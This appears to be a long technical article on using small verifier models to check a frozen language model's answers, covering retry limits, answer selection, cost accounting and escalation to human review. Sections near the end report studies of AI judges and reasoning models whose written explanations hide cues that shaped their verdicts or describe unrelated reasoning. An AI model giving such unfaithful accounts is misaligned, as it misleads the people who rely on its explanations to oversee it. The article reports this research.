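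Having several checkers read the same document can reduce the number of unsupported claims accepted, but it can also cause more supported claims to be rejected. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, combined three commercial models from different providers and counted a contradiction only when two of them agreed. One of the models alone accepted 33% of unsupported claims and rejected 11% of supported ones, while the combination accepted 23% and rejected 18%. However, on a sample of 2,992 claims, the most expensive model scored 79.6 alone, close to the whole system's 80.0, and the system still had to use that model on four claims out of five.

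If no document comes with the question, the system has to find evidence itself. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) uses a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to plan web searches, summarise the results and give a verdict. With careful prompts and no extra training, it was right on 76.4% of claims in a fact-checking test, ahead of earlier systems built on GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Searching takes time and several calls to the model for each claim. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a way to search less often. A panel without sources judges every claim, and the system looks for evidence only when the panel accepts a claim of a kind whose errors its members tend to miss together.

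A document check can establish only that an answer agrees with a source. Suppose a shop has cut its refund period from 30 days to 14, but its handbook still lists 30. If the frozen model answers "30 days", even a perfect document checker will accept the wrong answer. The check is weakest when the frozen model wrote its answer from the same handbook, because the verifier then has no additional evidence and can catch misquotations but not mistakes in the handbook itself.

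A second source helps only if its information has a different origin. Ten web pages that copied the same error are one piece of evidence. GauntletScore is meant to count sources with a common origin once, but Hobbs and Hinson switched off web search for their test, so they have no results on how well this works. Someone also has to keep the documents correct and up to date, which may cost more than running the verifier. A developer can estimate how often the sources lead the verifier to accept wrong answers by checking a sample of accepted answers against the facts themselves, such as the refunds the shop actually pays.

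## Acting on the verdict and counting the cost

After a rejection, a system can withhold the answer, retry, escalate, or ask the frozen model to revise the answer using the verifier's criticism. Alternatively, it can generate several answers at the start and show the one the verifier prefers. The best choice depends on the verifier's error rates and the cost of attempts, checks, reviews and mistakes.

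### Withholding an answer

Withholding answers that the verifier scores poorly takes little compute, but it loses some correct answers. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) examined a 32-billion-parameter agent that fixes faults in real software, with a language model as the verifier. With one attempt per fault, the agent fixed 32.5% of them. When the system discarded every fix that scored below 0.5, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some working fixes and the system did not replace them. The system also discarded many bad fixes, a benefit that the success rate does not measure.

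Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 unit and a wrong one does *c* units of harm. Showing an answer with a chance *p* of being right is worth *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is above *c* / (1 + *c*). If a wrong answer does 4 units of harm, an answer is worth showing only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right.

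In the first section's example, the frozen model got 800 of 1,000 answers right. If each right answer shown gains one unit and each wrong one loses four, showing every answer yields 800 − 4 × 200 = 0 units. Showing only the answers the verifier accepted (760 right and 60 wrong) yields 760 − 4 × 60 = 520 units.

### The limit of retrying

Retrying gives the frozen model another chance after a false reject, but also gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong answer. Let *p* now be the chance that the frozen model solves a particular question in one attempt, *t* the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and *f* the false-accept rate. If the system retries until the verifier accepts, the chance that the accepted answer is right is

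*tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. With *t* at 95%, *f* at 30% and a question that the frozen model solves one time in ten, the result is 0.095 / 0.365, or 26%. More attempts only make it more likely that the verifier accepts something:

| Attempts allowed | Right answer shown | Wrong answer shown | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 27.0% | 63.5% |
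| 2 | 15.5% | 44.1% | 40.3% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 66.3% | 10.3% |
| 10 | 25.8% | 73.2% | 1.1% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, gave an early statement of this limit. They used the standard tests of two programming benchmarks as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the standard tests, those from weaker models failed the larger set more often. A weak model therefore can't catch up with a strong one by retrying if the strong model's first attempts are correct more often than the weak model's accepted programs. A model that solves the question in the table more than 26% of the time in one attempt is a better choice than unlimited retries.

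Stroebl and colleagues also tested how many attempts are best when wrong programs do harm. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in that test, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts were mostly on hard problems, where an accepted program was more likely to be wrong. This effect was weaker for some models, and many more attempts were worthwhile when errors did little harm.

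Their verifier never rejected a correct program. Iyengar extended the analysis to verifiers that do, which gives the formula above. The formula assumes that attempts at the same question are independent, so it may be less accurate if the frozen model keeps producing near-copies of one answer. The system should stop at the first acceptance, since further attempts can't improve on an accepted answer under this rule. In simulations based on measured results from programming contests, stopping early saved 5% to 25% of the budget with about the same success rate.

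### Why pooled precision overstates the result

The share of accepted answers that are right is called *precision*. It is usually higher when measured on one attempt per question than when the system retries rejected answers. Suppose the frozen model solves the easy half of the questions 90% of the time and the hard half 10% of the time, and the verifier has the same error rates as before. After one attempt per question, 76% of accepted answers are right. If the system retries every question until the verifier accepts an answer, 97% of the answers to easy questions are right but only 26% of those to hard questions, for an average of 61%.

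The pooled 76% is higher because most of the answers accepted on the first attempt are to easy questions. Retrying adds answers to hard questions whose first answers the verifier rejected. Verifier gain also uses pooled precision, so although it predicted the results of retrying well in Lu and colleagues' tests, it could be too optimistic for a system whose questions vary widely in difficulty.

Real questions vary widely in difficulty. Llama 3 8B solved competition problems from MATH 27% of the time on average. If the problems had all been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one right answer to 96% of them. Iyengar calculated from the success rates on individual problems that the true figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved about a third of the problems.

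The verifier's error rates also vary with question difficulty, which adds to the problem. On graduate-level science questions, Iyengar used error rates pooled across questions to predict the gain from taking the majority verdict of nine checks per answer instead of relying on one check. Each check used a judge drawn at random from eight language models. With 64 answers per question, the predicted gain was 10.0 points, but the actual gain was 4.8. Using each question's own error rates gave a prediction of 4.6. A developer should therefore sample several answers to each test question, calculate precision for each question, and then average the results.

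### Choosing among several answers

The system can also generate a fixed number of answers and compare them, instead of stopping at the first one the verifier accepts. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter scoring verifier and a 32-billion-parameter solver. Theirs is one of the few direct tests of a small verifier on a much larger model. They trained the verifier on labelled answers, without verification chains from a teacher, but DeepSeek had already distilled the verifier's base model from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The table gives accuracy with 32 answers per question.

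| Method | AIME 2025 | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Highest-scoring solution | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Vote weighted by score | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| Average score with a penalty for rare answers | 69.1% | 65.6% |

Taking the highest-scoring solution did worse than voting on the AIME, because a single wrong solution with a very high score can determine the answer. The last method reduces this risk by penalizing answers that few solutions reach. If *n* of the *N* solutions reach an answer, its score is their average score minus 0.5 × ln *N* / (*n* + 1), so an answer that appears only once needs a much better average to win. The gain over voting was small, at 2.5 points on the AIME, which is less than one of its 30 problems. But the method beat voting on all four tests, including GPQA, where the verifier scored science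 solutions after training on mathematics.

The verifier scored 32 solutions with only 2% of the computation needed to generate them. Montgomery and colleagues compared it with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning verifier, which took over 50% more computation than generating the solutions, or about 76 times as much as the scoring verifier. Most of that difference comes from size. A 1.5-billion-parameter model does about one twenty-first as much work per token, so if it wrote chains of reasoning as long as Heimdall's, checking would take roughly 7% of the computation used for generation, or three to four times as much as scoring. The delay from writing out the reasoning may be a bigger disadvantage, since a model writes a chain one token at a time but can read a finished solution in a single pass.

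In Mid-Harness, too, verifiers that wrote no reasoning took less computation to run. Step-by-step verifiers can save computation by checking less often. In several set-ups in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025), checking every fourth step of AIME solutions reached about the same peak accuracy as checking every step, with less computation.

### More attempts or more checking

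Computation spent on checking could instead pay for more answers and a majority vote. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two uses at equal cost. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B solved competition problems, and a copy trained on GPT-4o's verification chains checked the solutions. The total cost of *S* solutions with *V* checks each is proportional to

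*S*(1 + λ*V*),

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. Here λ was 2, so one solution with 32 checks cost as much as 65 solutions without any.

Given the same number of solutions, the verifier looked much better than voting, and it needed only a quarter as many to match it. But once Singhi and colleagues counted the computation used for checking, the verifier needed eight times as much computation as voting to match it, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so checking became worthwhile only after that. The verifier helped most on the hardest problems, where the majority is often wrong. Training was also worthwhile, because the distilled verifier needed much less computation than a prompted one to reach the same accuracy.

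A developer who uses both should increase the number of solutions faster than the number of checks per solution as the budget grows. In Singhi and colleagues' fitted rule, the best number of solutions grows with the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution grows with the budget to the power 0.39. With ten times the budget, the developer would generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often. Iyengar tested an adapted version of this rule. It came within 0.1 points of the best possible allocation on MATH-500 and within 1.2 points on GPQA, but fell 12 points short on a test that also involved choosing among solvers of different sizes. Using a small set of labelled questions to choose the allocation was more reliable than any fixed rule.

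The results are less discouraging for small verifiers than they first appear. The solver and the verifier were the same size, and a verifier a tenth as large would use about a tenth of the compute per check. Montgomery and colleagues' scoring verifier beat Heimdall at every compute budget up to roughly that needed to generate 32 solutions. Voting also requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. For an essay or a piece of advice there may be no majority, so extra attempts are of little use without a way to choose between them.

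### Weaver: many verifiers distilled into one

Weaver reduces the cost of checking by distilling the scores of a whole pool of verifiers into one small model. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, started with 33 open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and had them judge 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. To weight their votes, Weaver estimates each verifier's error rates from how often the verifiers agree. If two verifiers make independent mistakes, the share of answers that both accept is

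*a t*<sub>1</sub>*t*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *a*) *f*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub>,

where *a* is the frozen model's accuracy and *t* and *f* are each verifier's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. With enough pairs, a program can solve for all the rates. It needs labels for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate *a* and set thresholds. But verifiers often share mistakes, and a group with a common blind spot agrees often, so this method may give it too much weight.

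Choosing the answer with the highest pooled score gave an average accuracy of 87.7% on four tests, compared with 72.2% for majority voting. The researchers then trained a text classifier with about 400 million parameters to predict the pooled score from the question and answer alone. The classifier kept 98.2% of the pool's accuracy. This method distills only scores, since the classifier receives none of the pool's reasoning.

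The 98.2% overstates how much of the improvement the small model kept, because the frozen model's first answers were already fairly accurate. On MATH-500, first answers scored 78.0%, the pool 93.4% and the small model 91.4%, so the small model kept 87% of the improvement. On the other three tests it kept between 85% and 95%. The small model also needed many training examples from the same test. When trained on 80% of the GPQA questions, it scored 71.8% on the rest, but when trained on 5%, it scored 42.6%, no better than taking the first answer.

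The paper reports that the small model saves 99.97% of the full pool's computation, but its figures per question, 35.35 exaFLOPs for the pool and 1.01 for the small model, give a saving of only 97.1% (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). Both totals probably include generating the 100 answers. The paper also reports that the small model adds 0.57% to the computation needed for generation, which would put generation at about 1.004 exaFLOPs and the small model's checks at about 0.006. The pool's checks would then take about 34.3 exaFLOPs, and the saving on checks alone would be 99.98%. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen's *Weaver*, a post about the project, does apply the 99.97% to verification only. A developer's total computation would fall about 35-fold, not the several thousandfold that 99.97% implies.

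The pooled scores may also be unreliable. When Iyengar used the published scores to choose among up to 64 answers, accuracy reached 93% on MATH-500 but only about 43% on GPQA. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reported 72.1% on GPQA's Diamond set with 100 answers. The gap between the two GPQA results is too large for the number of answers to explain, so a developer should test the pool on labelled questions before distilling it.

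### Revising an answer with the verifier's feedback

Scores are enough for retrying and choosing, but a reasoning verifier can also point out errors for the frozen model to fix. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) trains a verifier for this purpose with a method called STV. After each rejection, the solver revises its solution using the verifier's criticism, for up to 20 rounds.

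The verifier's teacher was the same model, Qwen3-8B, but it was given a reference solution, like the teacher in GenRM. The verifier learned from the teacher by on-policy distillation, without seeing the reference, and was also rewarded for correct verdicts.

The test used mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than 20% of the time. The model had solved each problem in the "hard" set at least once in 32 attempts, and had solved none in the "hardest" set.

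| System | Hard | Hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, one attempt | 17.8% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-8B with the trained 8-billion-parameter verifier | 27.4% | 5.5% |

The smaller solver beat Qwen3-32B, a model four times its size, on the hard set, but it had many more attempts. If the loop ran for all 20 rounds, it would take at least five times as much computation as one answer from Qwen3-32B. Even with an untrained verifier, the loop beat the larger model, scoring 20.6%. Training the verifier added another 6.8 points, and that gain is a better measure of the value of training than the comparison with Qwen3-32B. Training helped more on science questions, where it raised accuracy on the hardest set from 2.1% to 21.0%. One attempt by Qwen3-235B, about 30 times the solver's size, scored 8.0% on that set.

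Smaller verifiers also worked. With the same 8-billion-parameter solver, a trained 4-billion-parameter verifier reached 26.4%, and a trained 1.7-billion-parameter verifier reached 21.7%, slightly better than the untrained 8-billion-parameter verifier.

Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verdicts with true labels to separate the value of the criticism from that of the verdict. Criticism from the untrained verifier then raised accuracy on the hard set by 5.2 points over a bare message that the solution appeared to be wrong. Criticism from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points. Comparing verdicts alone would not measure this benefit of written reasoning.

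The training method mattered a great deal. Most distilled verifiers learn by imitating the teacher's written criticisms, but students trained this way did no better than the untrained verifier. Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone helped only slightly. The researchers suspect that imitation failed because the student never practised continuing from its own text. Khalifa and colleagues did succeed with imitation in ThinkPRM, but they tested the verifier's verdicts and its use in guiding search, not how well a solver could use its criticisms.

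The fixed limit on retrying doesn't apply to revision, because good criticism can raise the solver's chance of success from one attempt to the next. But the solver has to be able to use the criticism. Revision beat the same number of fresh attempts with the original Qwen3-8B, but not with a version that reinforcement learning had trained only to get its first attempt right. A frozen model can't be trained to use criticism, so a developer should compare revision with plain retrying before building a verifier that writes detailed criticism.

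### Escalating the doubtful answers

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, studied a rule with two thresholds. The system accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores, and escalates those in between. With a single threshold, sending every rejected answer to a person wastes reviews on answers that are almost certainly wrong, and accepting the rest lets through answers that barely passed.

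Suppose the verifier's score *w* is the true probability that an answer is right. If a review costs 20 units, showing a wrong answer costs 200 and discarding a right one costs 50, the expected costs are:

- 200(1 − *w*) for accepting,
- 50*w* for rejecting, and
- 20 for escalating.

To minimize cost, the system should accept when *w* is above 0.9, reject when it is below 0.4, and escalate in between. If a review cost 60 units, escalating would never minimize cost, so the system should accept when *w* is above 0.8 and reject otherwise.

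Kiyani and colleagues proved that a rule of this form is optimal if the verifier is *calibrated*, meaning that 70% of the answers it scores 0.7 are right, and so on for every score. A calibrated verifier saves money only if many of its scores are close to 0 or 1. If the frozen model is right 80% of the time, for example, a verifier that scores every answer 0.8 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

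Most verifiers are not well calibrated, especially those trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the paper also gives an algorithm that adjusts the two thresholds during use. The developer chooses a target for each error rate, such as a false-accept rate of 15%. The system escalates every answer that scores between the thresholds, plus a small random sample of those it would otherwise accept or reject. When a reviewed answer turns out to be wrong, the algorithm raises the upper threshold if the answer scored above it and lowers it slightly if not. It uses right answers to adjust the lower threshold in the same way. Without the random sample, the algorithm would have no data on errors among the answers the system accepts.

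The guarantee covers any verifier and any sequence of questions. With high probability, each error rate stays below its target plus an allowance that shrinks as the system handles more answers. The largest term in the allowance is

√(2 ln(4/δ) / (*Nq*)),

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, *q* the share of confident verdicts that the system sends for review, and *N* the number of wrong answers so far (or right answers, for the false-reject rate). With δ at 5% and *q* at 10%, this term is 30 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and 3 points after 100,000. The formal guarantee therefore means little for a small system, although the measured error rates settled near their 15% targets in the experiments. It also covers only the average over all questions, so the verifier could still accept most of the errors in one subject. And it treats the reviewer as always right.

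In the experiments, the number of reviews saved depended on how decisive the scores were. On small Sudoku puzzles, where the system checked each digit as the model proposed it, reviewing every step solved 44.2% of puzzles with an average of 5.32 reviews. The two-threshold rule solved 43.1% with 2.87 reviews, 46% fewer. With a looser target, the rule solved 39.0% with 1.24 reviews, and with no reviews the system solved 33.6%. The scores were less decisive on the hardest MATH problems, where the rule reduced reviews from 2.8 to 2 per problem and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 60%.

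### A cost example

Suppose an answer from the frozen model costs 1 unit, a check costs 0.02 units and a human review costs 20. The verifier from the first section accepts 820 of 1,000 answers, and the system escalates the other 180.

| Item | Cost in units |
|---|---|
| 1,000 answers | 1,000 |
| 1,000 checks | 20 |
| 180 reviews | 3,600 |
| Total | 4,620 |

Reviewing all 1,000 answers without a verifier would take 21,000 units, so the verifier saves 78%. But 60 wrong answers still reach users, even if the reviewers never make a mistake.

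The checks and reviews cost 3,620 units and catch 140 errors, or about 26 units per error. Catching the remaining 60 by reviewing everything would cost another 16,380 units, or 273 per error, which is worthwhile only if each undetected error does more than 273 units of harm. Rajput and colleagues found with GPT-4.1 that escalation can become expensive when a verifier rejects a large share of answers. The saving therefore depends on the frozen model's accuracy and the false-reject rate.

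When people review the rejected answers, the amount of computation hardly matters. Replacing the scoring verifier with a reasoning verifier of the same size, at roughly 0.07 units per check, would raise the total from 4,620 to 4,670 units. A reasoning verifier as large and wordy as Heimdall, at about 1.55 units per check, would raise it to 6,150. If that larger verifier also caught 20 of the 60 missed errors, the extra checks and reviews would take 1,930 units, or about 97 per error, which is still much less than reviewing everything. If the system only votes among answers or retries, the computation used for checks could instead go to extra attempts at 1 unit each, so the case for the low-compute scoring verifier is much stronger.

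### Labels, training and replacing the frozen model

The example leaves out the work of building the verifier. Training can be quick, as ThinkPRM's hour and a half on one GPU showed, but producing the data often takes a lot of work. Montgomery and colleagues sampled answers from ten models to each of 32,000 problems. They discarded problems on which all ten answers were right or all were wrong, and trained on 11,420 groups of answers. They could label the answers automatically because they had an answer key. STV also needs reference solutions, and Weaver has to run its whole pool of verifiers to produce the training scores.

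Without an answer key, labels can cost more than everything else. Having people label 5,000 answers at 20 units each costs 100,000 units. The verifier in the example saves about 16 units per answer compared with reviewing everything, so it would recover this cost after roughly 6,100 answers. Regular checks on accepted answers add to the running cost. If a system handles 10,000 answers a month, grading 200 of the accepted ones each month adds 400 units per 1,000 answers handled.

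Some of this work has to be repeated when the provider replaces the frozen model. Iyengar measured how often faulty programs from 17 models passed a fixed set of tests. This false-accept rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that a weak model's accepted programs are wrong more often. The two findings are compatible because a weak model writes so many more faulty programs that, even if only a small share of them pass, they make up much of what is accepted.

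For verifiers that give scores, resetting the threshold may be enough. Iyengar used 19 reward models to compare wrong answers from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on MATH-500. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's errors. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 did, which is what chance would produce. The larger model's answers scored higher whether they were right or wrong, so a stricter threshold could remove the difference.

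A developer should therefore grade a sample of the new model's answers and adjust the threshold before retraining the verifier. If no threshold makes both the false-accept and false-reject rates acceptable, the verifier needs new training data. If retraining takes another 5,000 labels and the new model answers 50,000 questions before it is replaced, the labels would add 2 units per answer. In the example, the cost per 1,000 answers would rise from 4,620 to 6,620 units.

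## What the verifier's explanation tells a reader

When a system escalates a rejected answer to a person, a reasoning verifier can include its explanation with the verdict. In the earlier shirt example, the frozen model gave an original price of $48 instead of $50. Suppose the verifier rejects this and writes that step 1 is wrong because the discount applies to the original price.

The explanation is good evidence of where the answer is wrong, because the reader can check the arithmetic. If the arithmetic confirms the objection, the objection is correct regardless of how the verifier produced it. The explanation is weaker evidence of why the verifier rejected the answer. The verifier may have learned that school problems usually have round answers, in which case it might have rejected $48 whatever the chain contained. The explanation also can't show why the frozen model wrote $48, because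 the verifier read only the text. The frozen model may have misunderstood discounts or repeated a pattern from a similar problem.

### Finding the first wrong step

When a scoring verifier rates each step, a program can treat the first step below a threshold as the first error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5. With scores of 0.97, 0.91, 0.34 and 0.62, the program would pick step 3. If no step scored below 0.5, it would treat the whole solution as right. A user can ask a reasoning verifier to label every step or to name only the first wrong one. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult open-ended mathematics, compares these two ways of asking.

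Only the first error counts because it is often debatable whether later steps are wrong. If step 2 finds *x* = 2 when *x* is 3, step 3 may follow correctly from the wrong value. Khalifa and colleagues also noticed that ThinkPRM was more likely to reject steps after it had already rejected one, so its later rejections are less informative.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, built the usual test of this skill. They collected 3,400 solutions by 12 open models, and mathematicians marked the first wrong step in each or marked the solution as sound. If *e* is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier picks exactly the right step, and *s* the share of sound solutions that it passes, then

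F1 = 2*es* / (*e* + *s*).

A verifier that finds 60% of the errors and passes 90% of the sound solutions scores 72. One that passes everything scores 0.

Even experts find this hard. A solution stayed in the benchmark only if three of at most five annotators agreed, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions. Among the remaining flawed solutions to the hardest problems, the first three annotators agreed on only 48%. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the cases where a reader would most want help.

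### How well small verifiers find errors

In 2024, the best 7-billion-parameter verifier in Zheng and colleagues' tests had an average F1 of 56.5, compared with 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini. Small verifiers have since improved. The 2026 survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* lists scores for GenPRM-7B, a reasoning verifier, that average 80.5 when it takes the majority of eight checks.

Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, trained even smaller verifiers to check mathematical proofs by Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Claude wrote each step in both ordinary language and Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Lean checked the steps in order, and the first step to fail and all later ones were labeled "incorrect". A language model then separated mathematical errors from faults in the Lean code, so the researchers could discard the coding faults. The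 verifiers received only the ordinary-language version.

They learned by reinforcement learning, without a teacher's verification chains. For a proof with both right and wrong steps, the reward was

0.7 × (share of right steps accepted) × (share of wrong steps rejected) + 0.3 if the overall verdict was right.

Because of the multiplication, a verifier that marks every step the same way gets no credit for its step labels. The table compares 4-billion-parameter verifiers with much more capable prompted models.

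| Verifier | LeanPRM-Bench: every step labelled correctly | ProcessBench: F1 | PRMBench: first error found | IMO-GradingBench: balanced accuracy on whole proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K's human labels | 60.3 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on Lean's labels | 74.7 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 75.3 | 79.8 | 47.1 | 83.2 |
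| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted | 78.3 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |

A 4-billion-parameter verifier does about as well as the strongest models on ProcessBench's short solutions. The better of the two trained verifiers scores 17 to 19 points below the strongest models on proofs for International Mathematical Olympiad-level problems. It nearly matches them on LeanPRM-Bench, but those proofs came from the same process as its training data. Doubling the verifier's size to 8 billion parameters made almost no difference on that benchmark (75.0), while a 0.6-billion-parameter verifier scored 21 points lower.

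The ranking of the two trained verifiers changes between tests, partly because the tests define errors differently. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid, whereas Lean rejects any step that the proof does not fully justify. Lean's labels also contain mistakes. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 steps from each of the two most common kinds of mathematical error, without seeing the labels, and judged 13 of the 30 sound in each case. A reader should know which standard the verifier learned, because "Step 4 is wrong" may mean that the step is false or only that it needs another line of argument.

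Knowing where an error is can be useful without any explanation, because the frozen model can keep the steps before the error and rewrite the rest. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, using a 7-billion-parameter scoring verifier. Its teacher was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. The researchers found that steps tend to be better when the teacher strongly favours the sub-networks it picks and when this preference stays steady within the step. They turned these patterns into a score for each step and trained the verifier to predict it from the text alone.

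Five models of up to about 16 billion parameters then rewrote their solutions from the lowest-scoring step. Average accuracy was 1.4 to 1.7 points higher than with the best competing verifier. However, the study measured only final answers and didn't check whether the lowest-scoring step was wrong. The teacher's scores are also relative to the other steps in the same solution, so even a perfect solution has a lowest-scoring step. A developer who shows that step to a reader as an error could therefore mislead them.

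### Why the verifier rejected the answer

The verification chain comes before the verdict and can influence it, and Khalifa and colleagues present the chain as showing the verifier's reasoning. But other parts of the input can influence the verdict without appearing in the chain. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reports an example from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning models seldom mentioned hints in the question, even when the hints had clearly changed their answers.

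Tapwal and colleagues looked for a similar effect in language models acting as judges. The models chose between two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by an older program, and explained their choice. They judged the same summaries with no labels, true labels, swapped labels or an impressive but meaningless badge. A judge that relies only on the text should give the same verdict and much the same reasons each time, but the labels and badges substantially affected the judgments. The researchers also measured how much the explanation changed when the verdict stayed the same, since a judge can adapt its reasons to the label without changing its choice. The judges were markedly more consistent when they first had to write notes with quotations from the document, then score the summaries using those notes unaltered.

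**Correct verdicts with poor reasons** are another warning sign. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to write a reference explanation for each pair of responses, then to check whether a judge's explanation contained the same main reason. The table gives results on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences between responses.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Share of correct verdicts without the main reason |
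|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.8% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, version that reasons at length | 72.5% | 34.9% |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32 billion parameters | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5, reasoning at length | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning at length | 79.9% | 12.5% |

The judges' accuracies are within eight points of each other, but the reasons given by the small judge, Qwen3-4B, are far less reliable than those of the largest models. Many of its correct verdicts may be lucky guesses. It gave a correct verdict without the main reason on 32.6% of the pairs and a wrong verdict on 27.2%. If its wrong verdicts also lacked the main reason, it was right on only 55% of the pairs where it missed that reason, close to the 50% expected from guessing. By the same calculation, the Reward Reasoning Model was right 64% of the time. It may have used cues that it did not write down, or had good reasons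 that differed from Gemini's.

The Reward Reasoning Model was rewarded only for its verdicts, and Lai and colleagues' training results show the risk. Rewarding a 14-billion-parameter judge only for correct verdicts raised the share of verdicts given without the main reason from 40.0% to 46.9%. When the judge was also rewarded for the reason, the share fell to 29.2% and its verdicts were slightly better.

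*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, by Wang and colleagues, gives an example of a correct verdict supported by a poor reason. A user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the second of two responses, as human experts did, so a reader who saw only the verdicts would think the two judges equally careful. The reason in o3's explanation was that the first response broke the limit and left out the product's name. The reason in o3-mini's was that the second response used emoji and stated that its advertisements were under 100 characters.

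Judges of single answers can have the same problem. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reviewers read a weak Qwen judge's reasoning and classified 30% to 75% of its correct rejections as "lucky" because the judge had not done the checks needed to justify them.

**Whether a verdict follows from its stated reasons** is easier to test, because it takes only the text. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, used language models to score each explanation on whether its claims are supported, whether it covers the important issues, and whether its claims are enough to justify the verdict. For the last of these, each criterion has a weight, and the difference between responses A and B on it runs from −1 (B is much better) to 1 (A is much better). The support for choosing A is

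sum over criteria of weight × the lowest difference that the explanation allows.

Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and clarity 0.3. The judge's explanation shows that A leads by at least 0.5 on accuracy but doesn't cover clarity, where the difference could be as low as −1. The support is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.05, which is positive, so the verdict for A follows even if B is much clearer. If the lead on accuracy were only 0.4, the support would be −0.02, and the verdict would also require a comparison of clarity.

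Sun and colleagues used these scores to choose which judgments by GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B to use as training examples for 8-billion-parameter judges. Compared with selecting by verdict alone, this raised the Qwen judge's accuracy from 73.5% to 76.2% on one benchmark and from 48.3% to 52.0% on another. Training on better-supported reasons can evidently improve verdicts too. But an explanation can pass all three checks even if the judge reached its verdict another way.

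In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) give an extreme example of an explanation that contains the right information but still misleads. They trained models to include claims about a program's verdict in their reasoning, and trained a small added component to predict the verdict from the models' hidden states at those claims. In a test with computer code, the claims matched the program's verdict 98.6% of the time, but the fluent explanations around them described unrelated algorithms.

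### Why the frozen model gave the answer

A verifier reads the frozen model's written reasoning, but the model may not have reached its answer that way. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives an example in which a model calculates 15% of 80. It multiplies by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then writes that 80 × 0.2 is 12. The correct product is 16, so the two errors cancel and the answer is right. A verifier could find both errors without explaining where the 12 came from. Perhaps the model recalled the answer and filled in the steps to match.

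Advani collected 10,734 pieces of reasoning from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on school mathematics, science questions and questions that require combining several facts. Three language models scored each step 1 if it was right, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. Advani classed a piece of reasoning as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. By this measure, 50% to 69% of the correct answers, depending on the model, had flawed reasoning.

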